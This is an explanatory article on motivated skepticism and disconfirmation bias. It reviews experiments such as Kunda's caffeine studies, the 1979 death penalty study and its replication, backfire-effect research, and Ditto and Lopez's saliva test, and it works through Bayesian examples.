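# Motivated skepticism and disconfirmation bias: how people judge evidence for unwelcome conclusions

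## What it means to scrutinize an unwelcome conclusion more harshly

Motivated skepticism is the tendency to examine evidence more harshly because its conclusion is unwelcome. It is a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Francis Bacon, quoted in Nickerson (1998), *Confirmation Bias*, was already complaining in 1620 that people who have adopted an opinion neglect or set aside whatever counts against it. MacCoun (1998), *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, dates the earliest rigorous experiment to 1977. Psychologists and political scientists have since disagreed about how large the effect is, what causes it and how often it is a mistake.

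Suppose two women read a medical article linking caffeine to a serious disease in women. One drinks six cups of coffee a day, and she wonders whether the sample was big enough and whether people report their coffee habits accurately. The other hardly drinks coffee and accepts the article without raising these questions. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes her own experiment with such an article, in which women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such gap, although they presumably held much the same beliefs about coffee, and among women the gap appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. Kunda concluded that the heavy consumers doubted the article because they had something to lose.

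### Wishes and beliefs

A second term, disconfirmation bias, refers to the tendency to scrutinize arguments more harshly, and try harder to refute them, when they conflict with what one already believes or favours. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that an argument at odds with a reader's beliefs sets off a deliberate search of memory for material to undermine it, while a compatible argument does not. They wanted to explain the prior belief effect, the tendency to judge an argument stronger when one already accepts its conclusion. In a footnote they add that their model has no explicit motivational component. It requires only that the argument conflict with the reader's beliefs, though they leave open whether a wish to undermine the argument might start the search.

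Evidence that contradicts a person's beliefs is usually also unwelcome. A committed opponent of the death penalty thinks that executions do not deter murder, and would dislike learning that they do. But evidence can also be only one of these. A woman whose mother and sister both had a disease may half expect to be diagnosed with it. The diagnosis is unwelcome but contradicts nothing she firmly believes, and she may still demand a second test. A student who is certain that he failed an exam may get a letter saying he passed. The letter contradicts his belief and delights him, so if he checks it for a clerical error, his wishes are not the reason.

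In real cases, an unwelcome conclusion can contradict a belief as well as a hope. Kunda points out that college students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so bad medical news is both unexpected and unwanted. Elections make the two easier to separate, because many people expect their own side to lose. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people whom they wanted to win the 2016 US presidential election and whom they expected to win, then showed them polling evidence that favoured one candidate or the other. People changed their beliefs most when the evidence matched the result they wanted, and this accounted for more of the change than whether the evidence matched the result they expected. The experiment measured how far people changed their beliefs, not how hard they scrutinized the polls, so it is better evidence that wishes and beliefs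 have separate effects than that wishes produce skepticism.

In political research, disbelieving a conclusion is hard to separate from disliking it. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, define disconfirmation bias as spending more time and effort criticizing arguments whose conclusions conflict with one's attitude (incongruent arguments) than arguments whose conclusions agree with it (congruent arguments). An attitude such as support for gun control combines a belief about what works with a feeling about what is right, so an experiment that sorts people by attitude cannot show which of the two made them skeptical.

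### Choosing what to read, and moving further apart

If the heavy coffee drinker skips the article and searches for "health benefits of coffee" instead, she shows confirmation bias in her search for evidence. Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" broadly, for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, which makes disconfirmation bias one form of it. Taber and Lodge use the term only for the choice of what to look at. Their narrower sense is more useful here because biased search and biased judgment can occur separately. For example, someone can judge evidence fairly despite reading only one side, or read both sides and judge one of them unfairly.

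People can search for evidence one-sidedly even when they have no stake in the answer. Nickerson describes a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and must discover the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then test only more successive even numbers. If the rule is really "numbers increasing in size", every test comes back positive and they never find out that their guess was wrong.

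Harsh scrutiny may lead to attitude polarization, in which opposed people see the same evidence and each become more extreme in their own direction. People who read mixed evidence as supporting their existing view (psychologists call this biased assimilation) might well polarize, since each side accepts the half it likes. But they could also move in the same direction by different amounts. After reading the caffeine article, for example, both women could be more worried about coffee than before, with the heavy drinker's worry increasing less. MacCoun, reviewing the experiments up to 1998, judged the support for biased assimilation strong and the support for polarization weak.

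### Kunda's account of how a wish affects reasoning

Kunda's 1990 paper followed a long dispute over whether motives affect reasoning. In the 1970s, critics had argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation, because people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their prior beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda thought part of the problem was that researchers had seldom examined how wishes could affect reasoning. She started by dividing motives into two kinds.

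A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is. Experimenters create this goal by making mistakes more consequential without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. In the studies Kunda reviews, such participants relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the instruction had no effect if participants received it after seeing the information, which suggests that it changed how they processed the information and did not merely make them cautious in reporting a verdict.

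A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. According to Kunda, this goal affects what the person remembers. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university recalls more of her past successes than her failures, and comes up with theories about why her personality suits academic life. Everything she recalls may be true, but she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind, and perhaps an equally good case for the opposite conclusion. Similarly, the heavy coffee drinker is right that self-reports are unreliable, but she might not have thought of this if the article had praised coffee.

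Kunda also argued that this bias has limits, because people try to construct a justification "that would persuade a dispassionate observer" and give up the conclusion they wanted when they cannot. In one of her experiments with William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history trivia. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected him as a partner, and attributed more of his score to luck, but they still rated him above average. In another experiment on caffeine, with B. R. Sherman, readers with a reason to reject a study rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but still distinguished the strong parts of the method from the weak ones. People can therefore respond to the quality of an argument and still be biased about it.

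Kunda concedes that the evidence for a biased search of memory is mostly indirect. She infers the search largely from the fact that prior knowledge limits what people conclude, which means they must have consulted it. Her paper did not end the older dispute between motivational and cognitive explanations, and MacCoun remarked eight years later that such debates rarely produce clear winners. Kunda also raised the possibility that adding an accuracy goal to a directional one might make bias worse, because people who think harder can build better justifications. Nobody had seriously tested this at the time.

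### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich offered a simpler description in 1991, which he restated with Dawson and Regan in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). They say that people ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike. It is easy to answer yes to the first question, because all but the most outlandish claims have some support. It is very hard to reach a yes on the second, because almost any body of evidence has a flaw in how researchers collected it, how they analysed it or whom they studied. Someone who wants to accept a claim can also stop looking at the first piece of support, while someone who wants to reject it has reason to continue until they find a problem.

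Dawson and colleagues tested this with another of Wason's puzzles. Forty-four Cornell undergraduates filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned whether they scored high or low. Some then had to test the claim that every high scorer in a group of monks and rabbis had died early, and others the claim that every low scorer had. Four cards stood for four members of the group, with a score on one side and "early death" or "late death" on the other. Testing the claim about high scorers requires turning over the cards marked "high" and "late death", because a high scorer who died late would refute it. People usually overlook the late-death card. Among students whose own score implied an early death if the claim was true, 46% picked the right pair, compared with 10% of the rest. The difference is large, though the sample was small and only 13 students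 solved the puzzle. The result also makes it harder to argue that harsh scrutiny is the faulty half of the pattern, since the students with a motive to doubt reasoned better.

### Prior probability and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to locate where two readers differ. A reader begins with a prior probability that a claim H is true. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence D is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form the rule is:

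P(H|D) / P(not-H|D) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|not-H)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. When the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however well it fits the claim. Nickerson notes that people often consider only how well an observation fits a claim and overlook how probable the observation would be if the claim were false.

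Suppose both coffee drinkers start out thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that caffeine causes the disease, and the study's result really is four times as probable if caffeine is harmful as if it is harmless. The light drinker multiplies 1/4 by 4, gets even odds and ends at 50%. The heavy drinker has found fault with the sample and treats the likelihood ratio as only 1.5, so she gets odds of 0.375 and ends at about 27%. A third reader has no stake in coffee but has seen many health scares come to nothing. He starts at odds of 1 to 16, about 6%, accepts the ratio of 4 and ends at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

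The third reader finishes even more doubtful than the heavy drinker, though he did not discount the evidence. MacCoun calls this skeptical processing, in which a reader interprets the evidence without bias but reaches a different conclusion because he started with different beliefs. An experimenter who asked only for final opinions could not tell which of the two doubters had judged the study harshly.

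Readers can also agree on how probable a claim is but disagree about how probable it must be before they accept it. In the simple formula MacCoun gives, the threshold for accepting a claim is the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the combined harm of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. Someone who thinks it three times as bad to give up coffee for nothing as to go on drinking it at some risk will need a probability of 75% to accept that coffee is harmful. People who ask "Must I believe this?" may be setting a high threshold like this one, marking down the likelihood ratio, or both.

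### What experimenters measure

Researchers detect harsher scrutiny in four main ways. They ask people to rate the strength of an argument, time how long people spend on it, count the objections people raise, and compare people's beliefs before and after they read it. Taber and Lodge used all four methods in one project. These measures may not agree with each other.

People can rate an argument lower without scrutinizing it more. A reader who finds the conclusion implausible may give the argument a low rating at a glance, without spending any extra time reading it. Reading time measures effort but not its purpose, since a slow reader may be looking for flaws, surprised, or stuck on a long sentence. Counting objections is a more direct measure of the search for flaws, but the count depends on what people know. In Taber and Lodge's data, politically knowledgeable participants wrote more thoughts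 of every kind. A person can also distrust a study thoroughly without being able to say what is wrong with it.

Change of belief is the hardest to measure. Someone who already answers 9 on a nine-point scale has no room to become more extreme, and strong partisans, whom researchers most expect to polarize, are the most likely to start there. Taber and Lodge added together the answers to six questions so that fewer people would start at the limit. Results can also depend on whether researchers compare answers given before and after or ask people whether their views have shifted. MacCoun cites several experiments in which polarization appeared only in people's own reports of change. Scrutiny may also have no effect on belief. A reader who spends two minutes taking an argument apart may show a low rating, a long reading time and a list of objections, but still hold the same view as before.

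## The 1979 death penalty study and the claim that balanced evidence drives people apart

The idea that balanced evidence pushes opposed people further apart comes largely from one experiment with 48 undergraduates. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Both groups rated the study they agreed with as the better one, and both said their views had become stronger. Later researchers have found the same biased ratings but have mostly not found that views become stronger, at least when they measure the views themselves instead of asking people how their views have changed.

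### How the experiment worked

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students in class. They asked whether the students favoured capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then invited back 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose three answers were strong and consistent.

Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates before and after 14 states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. For some students the before-and-after study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and for others the study of neighbouring states did. Without this swap, students who preferred the study that supported their view might simply have preferred its method. The researchers also varied which result came first.

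The students first read a card giving only one study's result. They rated how far it had changed their support for the death penalty and their belief in deterrence, on scales from −8 to 8. They then read how the study was done, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. For example, critics of the neighbouring-states study said that ten other pairs of states might have given the opposite result, and the researchers replied that they had repeated the study with ten other pairs and found much the same. The students rated how well the study had been carried out and how convincing it was, wrote down their reasons, and rated their change of view again. They then repeated these steps for the other study.

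Death penalty supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average rating of 1.5 for how well it was done, and gave the opposing study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Opponents placed the study they agreed with near the middle of the scale, so most of the gap in their ratings came from their low opinion of the other one. This fits the idea that people scrutinize unwelcome conclusions more harshly. But the experiment had no neutral readers, so it cannot show which group's ratings were closer to fair.

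By the end, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. This divergence was less obvious when the students had seen only the results. At that stage, both groups said that the result showing deterrence had made them more favourable (by 1.3 points for supporters and 0.4 for opponents) and that the opposite result had made them less so (by 0.7 and 0.9). After reading the methods and criticisms, opponents said the study showing deterrence had moved them 0.9 points against the death penalty, and supporters said the study against deterrence had moved them 0.7 points in favour. The extra detail may have given them something to object to. It also included the researchers' replies to the criticisms, but a reader looking for a reason to dismiss a study could remember the criticism and forget the reply.

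### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues based their conclusion about polarization on students' own reports of how their views had changed, not on a comparison of each student's attitude before and after. A student who has just written an essay defending her position may feel surer of it, yet rate her opposition to the death penalty exactly as she did before. She might also say "this made me more opposed" only because she thinks the study she read was bad.

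Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to see how general the pattern was. Participants read essays on two controversial issues and again judged the essays in line with their existing views. The more biased their judgements were, the more attitude change they tended to report. On capital punishment, these reports of change polarized as they had in 1979. Comparing attitudes before and after reading did not show polarization.

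Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that researchers had been using "polarization" for two different changes: becoming more extreme, as when someone goes from moderate to strong support, and forming an opinion, as when someone neutral ends up moderately in favour. After people read mixed evidence, the move from moderate to extreme was "real but infrequent", so some individuals polarize, although the groups as a whole may not. The best-known exception comes from Taber and Lodge's experiments on other issues, gun control and affirmative action, in which some participants became more extreme.

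### Comparing people who read different evidence

Measuring attitudes twice does not solve every problem with the 1979 design. All 48 students read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group that had read something else. If the students' attitudes had changed, the cause might have been the evidence or simply thinking about the death penalty for an hour.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) dealt with this by randomly giving people different evidence. Its capital punishment experiment is the closest thing to a preregistered replication of the 1979 study, because Guess and Coppock registered the design and planned analyses before collecting data. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept those with clear and consistent views. Each participant read two reports adapted from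 the original materials. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that there was no clear pattern. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several figures in the published article, gives the sample as 686 participants, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents.

Of these, 118 read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had. Supporters rated the report that favoured deterrence 3.2 points better done than the opposing one, and opponents rated it 2.8 points worse. The gaps in 1979 were 3.1 and 1.8 points. Supporters also said they had moved 2.6 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 3.1 points further against it. Guess and Coppock had therefore reproduced both original results 35 years later with people who were not Stanford students.

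Comparing people who had read different reports produced a different result. The table shows the estimated effect of each additional report, measured on seven-point scales, after adjusting for participants' earlier answers and backgrounds.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence: report in favour | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Belief in deterrence: report against | −0.36 | −0.20 |
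| Support for death penalty: report in favour | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Support for death penalty: report against | −0.33 | −0.04 |

In all eight estimates, beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence, though only four estimates are clearly distinguishable from zero. Reading two reports in favour of deterrence instead of two against would raise belief in deterrence by about one point in either group. Each group's beliefs also moved more in response to the reports it disagreed with. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, but if people simply threw out unwelcome evidence, one would expect those reports to move them less.

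Support for the death penalty itself shifted less evenly between the two groups. Going from two reports against to two in favour would shift supporters by 0.68 of a point and opponents by only 0.23. The opponents did change their minds about deterrence, so perhaps deterrence was not why they opposed executions. Someone who thinks it wrong for the state to kill can accept that executions prevent some murders and still oppose them.

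Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans invented research for or against gun control. Most of the effects were close to zero. The clearest effect was that evidence against stricter gun laws reduced support for them by about 7 percentage points among people who had wanted them. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of an increase raised the hourly wage that people wanted by $0.60 among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. The effects in the capital punishment and minimum wage experiments were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

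Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the information. But in the minimum wage experiment, opinions were more spread out in one of the groups that saw a video on each side than in a group that watched videos about mundane legal requirements. Some people may have moved away from the evidence, or everyone may have moved toward it by different amounts. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average cannot rule out a few individuals moving the opposite way. They also suspect that people might react worse during a hostile argument than when reading a dry summary of research.

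Coppock has since generalized these results into a claim he calls "persuasion in parallel", which holds that opposed groups who receive the same information move in the same direction and by similar amounts. If supporters start at 6 on a seven-point scale and opponents at 2, and a study lowers both by 0.3, the two groups are still four points apart. Someone who saw only that gap might conclude that the study had persuaded no one. The evidence is stronger for movement in the same direction than for movement by similar amounts, given how differently support for the death penalty moved in the two groups.

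### The backfire effect

A more dramatic claim is that a correction alone can strengthen the false belief it is meant to remove. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, called this a backfire effect. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students' version added that an official report had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

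Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among the other students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people who argue vigorously against a correction can end up with more reasons in mind for their original belief than they started with.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives, and the result did not replicate. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in spring 2006 with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. They looked for backfire among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem and reported some, but they mention in a draft from two years earlier (Nyhan and Reifler, 2008) that only eight right-of-centre students fell into that category.

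Nyhan and Reifler's corrections on other subjects also had mixed results. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired. In the draft's estimates, it raised the probability that a conservative would "somewhat agree" with the claim from 35% to 48%. Another correction explained that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research but had not banned it. They expected liberals to believe in a ban, and the correction had little effect on liberals' beliefs but did not strengthen their belief in a ban. A fifth experiment, on a claim about the war in Afghanistan, found nothing of note and appears only in a footnote.

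The finding became much better known than its limits. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that people treated two results out of five as evidence that all corrections are counterproductive. He now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice". The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter made the largest attempt to reproduce it. Guess and Coppock, citing their work before publication, counted one case of backfire in 36 versions of the original design. The published project covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and reported no correction that could trigger backfire. Nyhan and Reifler then ran a joint experiment with Wood and Porter, in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates.

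There are a few exceptions. Guess and Coppock cite two studies in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate. A correction can backfire on people's intentions in this way even if it makes their beliefs more accurate.

Nyhan thinks false beliefs usually persist for more ordinary reasons. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its previous level. Politicians and sympathetic media can repeat a false claim long after the effect of a correction has faded. Many people never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

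### Rating a study unfairly and still moving toward it

Someone can judge a study unfairly and still learn from it. The heavy coffee drinker in the earlier example rated the caffeine study harshly, but it still raised her estimate of the risk. To become less worried, she would have had to treat a finding of harm as evidence of safety. This is much stranger than thinking the sample was too small, which may be why backfire is rare even though biased ratings are common.

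When evidence is mixed, discounting the unwelcome part is enough to polarize people. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder (odds of 4 to 1), and an opponent thinks the chance is 20% (odds of 1 to 4). They read two equally strong studies, one that finds deterrence (a likelihood ratio of 3) and one that does not (a ratio of 1/3). The supporter accepts the first ratio but weakens the second to 2/3, so his odds double and he rises from 80% to 89%. The opponent accepts the second ratio but weakens the first to 1.5, so her odds halve and she falls from 20% to 11%. This divergence can be rational if each has good reason to trust one study more. Lord and colleagues' prediction was therefore sensible, provided that people discount unwelcome evidence as heavily when they update their beliefs as when they rate the studies.

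Guess and Coppock's capital punishment data allow a rough test of whether balanced evidence polarizes people, because some participants read one report on each side and others read two inconclusive ones. Belief in deterrence was an estimated 0.28 points higher among supporters who read the mixed pair than among supporters who read the inconclusive pair, and 0.30 points higher among opponents. The difference for supporters could easily be chance, but polarization would require the mixed pair to lower opponents' belief in deterrence. The comparison is imperfect because a report that finds no pattern is itself some evidence against deterrence. Still, the data show no sign of polarization, even though participants who read the mixed pair rated the two reports about as unfairly as the students had in 1979. A supporter who calls a study badly done may partly be expressing dislike of its result,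 while also becoming less sure that executions deter murder.

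## The saliva test: scrutiny of bad news about oneself

Participants in the death penalty experiments already had settled views, and someone who has long believed that executions deter murder has some grounds for doubting a study that finds otherwise. To isolate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true, researchers need a subject on which people have a strong preference but no prior opinion. For their 1992 paper *Motivated Skepticism*, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez invented an enzyme deficiency. Participants would not want to have it, but they could not have read about it or already formed a view on how well a saliva test detects it.

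### When people stop looking

Ditto and Lopez began with an experiment about another person. Participants judged a student's intelligence by looking at damning information about him one card at a time, and could stop as soon as they reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. This summary comes from a newspaper article by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

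This fits the idea that people demand more evidence for a conclusion they dislike, but there is another explanation. People may assume that a likeable student is also clever, and so need more bad reports to change their minds even if they don't care about the answer. An unfamiliar enzyme avoids this problem because people have no first impression of it.

In the enzyme experiments, participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would turn green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so only the second group appeared to have the deficiency. That group waited about 30 seconds longer than the first before accepting the result. Across the two enzyme experiments, people who got the bad result were also more likely to test themselves again.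 They thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and they rated it as less accurate.

Ditto and Lopez concluded that people's wishes affect how much they think. People accept good news quickly but keep thinking about bad news, and the longer they think, the more reasons for doubt they find. Each of these reasons may be sound, like the heavy coffee drinker's doubts about self-reports. In *Motivated Thinking*, a review of this research, Molden and Higgins distinguish the amount of thinking from its quality, such as how critically people assess a given piece of evidence.

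### Unwelcome or just unexpected?

The disease was invented, so participants had no opinions about it. But most students would still have expected to be healthy, and that expectation alone could have made them wait.

Suppose a student thinks she has a 1 in 20 chance of having the deficiency (odds of 1 to 19), and that one strip in ten fails to turn green when it should. If green means healthy, an unchanged strip is ten times as probable if she is ill as if she is well, so her odds of being ill rise to 10 to 19, or about 34%. She is still more likely to be healthy with a faulty or slow strip, so it makes sense to wait, whatever result she hopes for. Waiting is also less trouble than worrying about an illness she does not have. If green means ill, an unchanged strip raises her odds of being healthy from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, or more than 99%, so she can throw the strip away.

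Later writers did not always distinguish wishes from expectations. Edwards and Smith cited Ditto and Lopez, among others, for the idea that people scrutinize arguments incompatible with their prior beliefs. But Ditto and Lopez had set out to vary what people wanted to be true, and any difference in prior belief was a complication.

Surprise can make people doubt a medical test. *How Do Patients and Health Workers Interact around Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Testing* reports interviews with patients in western Uganda about their malaria test results. Those who tested positive commonly said the result confirmed what they had expected. Doubts came mostly from patients who tested negative, slightly less than a third of whom expressed some. One woman did not know whether to believe her negative result because she still felt feverish in the evenings. Some of these patients felt ill and had no other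 diagnosis, so their doubts were reasonable. Their wishes may also have influenced these doubts, even though a negative result sounds like good news.

People who test themselves at home do not seem to distrust bad news more than good. In the survey *How do people respond to self-test results?*, 81% of the 108 people with an abnormal result said they had confidence in it, compared with 78% of the 411 people with a normal one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because people who buy a test may already suspect that something is wrong. But nearly 96% of those with a normal result said it had reassured them, so at least 72 people were reassured by a result they did not report having confidence in. This looks like the easy acceptance of good news that Ditto and Lopez described.

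Research on how people explain their own successes and failures gives better evidence that wishes matter apart from expectations. Molden and Higgins describe a 1982 experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan in which participants took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bike hard, and then learned whether they had done well or badly on the test. Some got this feedback one minute after cycling, when they were still worked up and knew the exercise was why. Others got it after nine minutes, when they had calmed down. Both groups explained success and failure in much the same way. But people who got the feedback after five minutes, when they were still worked up but no longer connected this with the cycling, strongly tended to credit success to ability and blame failure on bad luck.

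A few minutes' difference in timing should not have changed how well people expected to do. It seems to have changed how strongly they felt about the result, and their excuses changed too. The experiment shows that feelings affect the excuses people make, but not that they affect how long people examine the evidence.

### Telling a reliable test from an unreliable one

If people think harder about bad news, they should also be better at noticing whether the evidence for it is any good. Ditto, Scepansky, Munro and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998). In the experiment that Molden and Higgins describe, everyone was told that they had tested positive for TAA, an invented enzyme. Half were told that TAA was good for their health and half that it was bad. The test's false-positive rate, which is how often it detects the enzyme in people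 who do not have it, was 10% for some participants and 0.05% for others.

People who thought TAA was good for them judged the test highly valid whichever rate they had heard. Those who thought it was bad for them largely dismissed the less reliable test and judged the more reliable one somewhat more valid. Only the people with bad news took the rate into account, although both groups should have.

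The difference between the two tests is large. If both always detect TAA when it is present, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 with the less reliable test (1 divided by 0.10) and 2,000 with the more reliable one (1 divided by 0.0005). Someone who starts out thinking she has a 1 in 20 chance of having the enzyme should end at about 34% after the first and 99% after the second. Having doubts about the less reliable test was therefore sensible, and people who were pleased with their result should have had the same doubts. But participants with bad news rated the better test only somewhat more valid, although it gave false positives 200 times less often. They were more careful than the others but probably still biased. (A rating of how valid a test seems is not a probability, so this comparison is rough.)

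Ditto and colleagues also found that people became much less critical of bad news when the researchers prevented them from giving it extra thought. One way to do this is to give people a distracting second task. The result suggests that finding objections takes effort, as Ditto and Lopez had proposed. If people rejected bad news simply because they disliked it, distracting them should make little difference, since disliking something takes no effort.

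Wanting to avoid a conclusion can therefore have some of the same effects as wanting to get the answer right. According to Kunda, people with an accuracy goal also put more effort into reasoning and attend more carefully to relevant information. But someone with an accuracy goal should do this for good news too.

### Heavy coffee drinkers

Kunda's experiments with the caffeine article, first published in 1987, used a real habit instead of an invented illness. They help answer the objection about expectations, because heavy caffeine consumers were no harder to convince than light ones when the article linked caffeine only to mild health problems. If they had doubted the serious version just because they believed caffeine was harmless, they should have doubted the mild version as well. Drinking coffee every day and feeling fine probably doesn't explain why they resisted only the serious version,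 since most of these women would also have noticed a mild problem.

Kunda had asked readers how convincing the article was. Shelly Chaiken and colleagues later measured readers' effort as well. They gave people reports claiming a strong or a weak link between caffeine and health risks. The women with most reason to feel threatened were again the least convinced. According to Molden and Higgins, these women also tried hardest to find flaws in the research and found the most.

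These women chose how much coffee to drink, so the heavy drinkers might have found more flaws because they already knew more about caffeine. Reed and Aspinwall (1998), in *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information*, compared women who had the same habit but were in different states of mind. They gave 66 students evidence for and against a link between caffeine and a breast disease. Some of the students had first filled in a questionnaire that asked them to recall their past acts of kindness. Among the frequent caffeine drinkers, those who had done this were more open to the evidence of risk and less biased in how they handled it. Recalling acts of kindness teaches people nothing about caffeine, so it is hard to explain the difference by what the women knew or expected. More plausibly, feeling good about themselves made the news less threatening.

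Researchers can also avoid this problem by creating the preference in the experiment. In *Motivated Reasoning* (2000), Jain and Maheswaran led people to prefer a brand more or less strongly, then showed them a message with strong or weak arguments that agreed or disagreed with this preference. In both experiments, people processed the message more systematically when it went against their preference. This makes it less likely that the coffee results came only from differences between heavy and light drinkers, although someone who has just learned to prefer a brand has presumably also come to believe that it is better.

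### A logic puzzle with a threatening answer

Longer waits and lower ratings do not show that anyone reasoned better. Testing that requires a problem with a correct answer, such as Wason's card puzzle. In its original form, the four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the E and the 7 can break the rule, because the E could have an odd number behind it and the 7 could have a vowel. The 4 cannot break it, because the rule also allows consonants to have even numbers.

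Dawson and colleagues put the usual success rate at about 20%. Most people who fail either choose the 4 or leave out the 7. Offering money does not seem to help, so wanting to get the answer right is apparently not enough. Telling people to look for violations helps a little. When researchers also gave them reasons to suspect the rule, about 35% found the answer.

Dawson and colleagues thought that a wish to disprove the rule might work better. An earlier experiment had given some evidence for this, but it had a flaw. People imagined that they were buying a car and tested a rule that buyers of one make are always satisfied, or always dissatisfied. When the rule predicted dissatisfaction, 64% chose the card that could refute it, compared with 27% when it predicted satisfaction. But the card that could refute the dissatisfaction rule said "satisfied buyer", and people tended to choose that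 card whichever rule they were testing, perhaps because they preferred to look at something pleasant.

In the experiment on emotions and early death, everyone saw the same cards. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so whether a student felt threatened depended on how the rule matched his or her score. If three of the eleven threatened students who solved the puzzle had failed, the gap in success rates would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The experimenter also helped the students by telling them to pick exactly two cards.

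The second experiment used 80 Cornell students and left out this hint. In each small group, one student named a stereotype about a group they belonged to, and the experimenter turned it into a rule such as "All women are bad drivers". Everyone then chose which of four people they would need to know more about to test the rule. Only the woman, who might drive well, and the good driver, who might be a woman, could refute this one.

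| Stereotype | About the student's own group | About another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% correct (31 students) | 16% correct (25 students) |
| Positive | 14% correct (14 students) | 20% correct (10 students) |

Students reasoned better only when the rule was both negative and about their own group. As in the first experiment, nearly everyone picked the obvious case, and the difference came from whether they also picked the case people usually overlook.

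Dawson and colleagues considered whether students did better simply because they knew stereotypes about their own group well. They argued against this because students did no better with positive stereotypes about their own group, which should be just as familiar. But only 24 students tested positive stereotypes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of familiarity. Knowing a counterexample could also explain the result, and this check does not address that possibility. A woman who drives well is herself a counterexample to "All women are bad drivers". Knowing this may lead her to the right card, by prompting her to check whether the good driver is a woman, even if the rule doesn't offend her. An empathetic woman who tests "All women are empathetic" has no such counterexample in herself.

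This explanation fits the early-death experiment less well, because a living student cannot be an example of someone who died late. But the students may have disbelieved the rule as well as disliked it, and people who suspect that a rule is false also do somewhat better at the puzzle. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that threatened people search more effectively for counterexamples. They are less reliable for estimating the size of the benefit, because they had 124 participants in all and no preregistered analyses.

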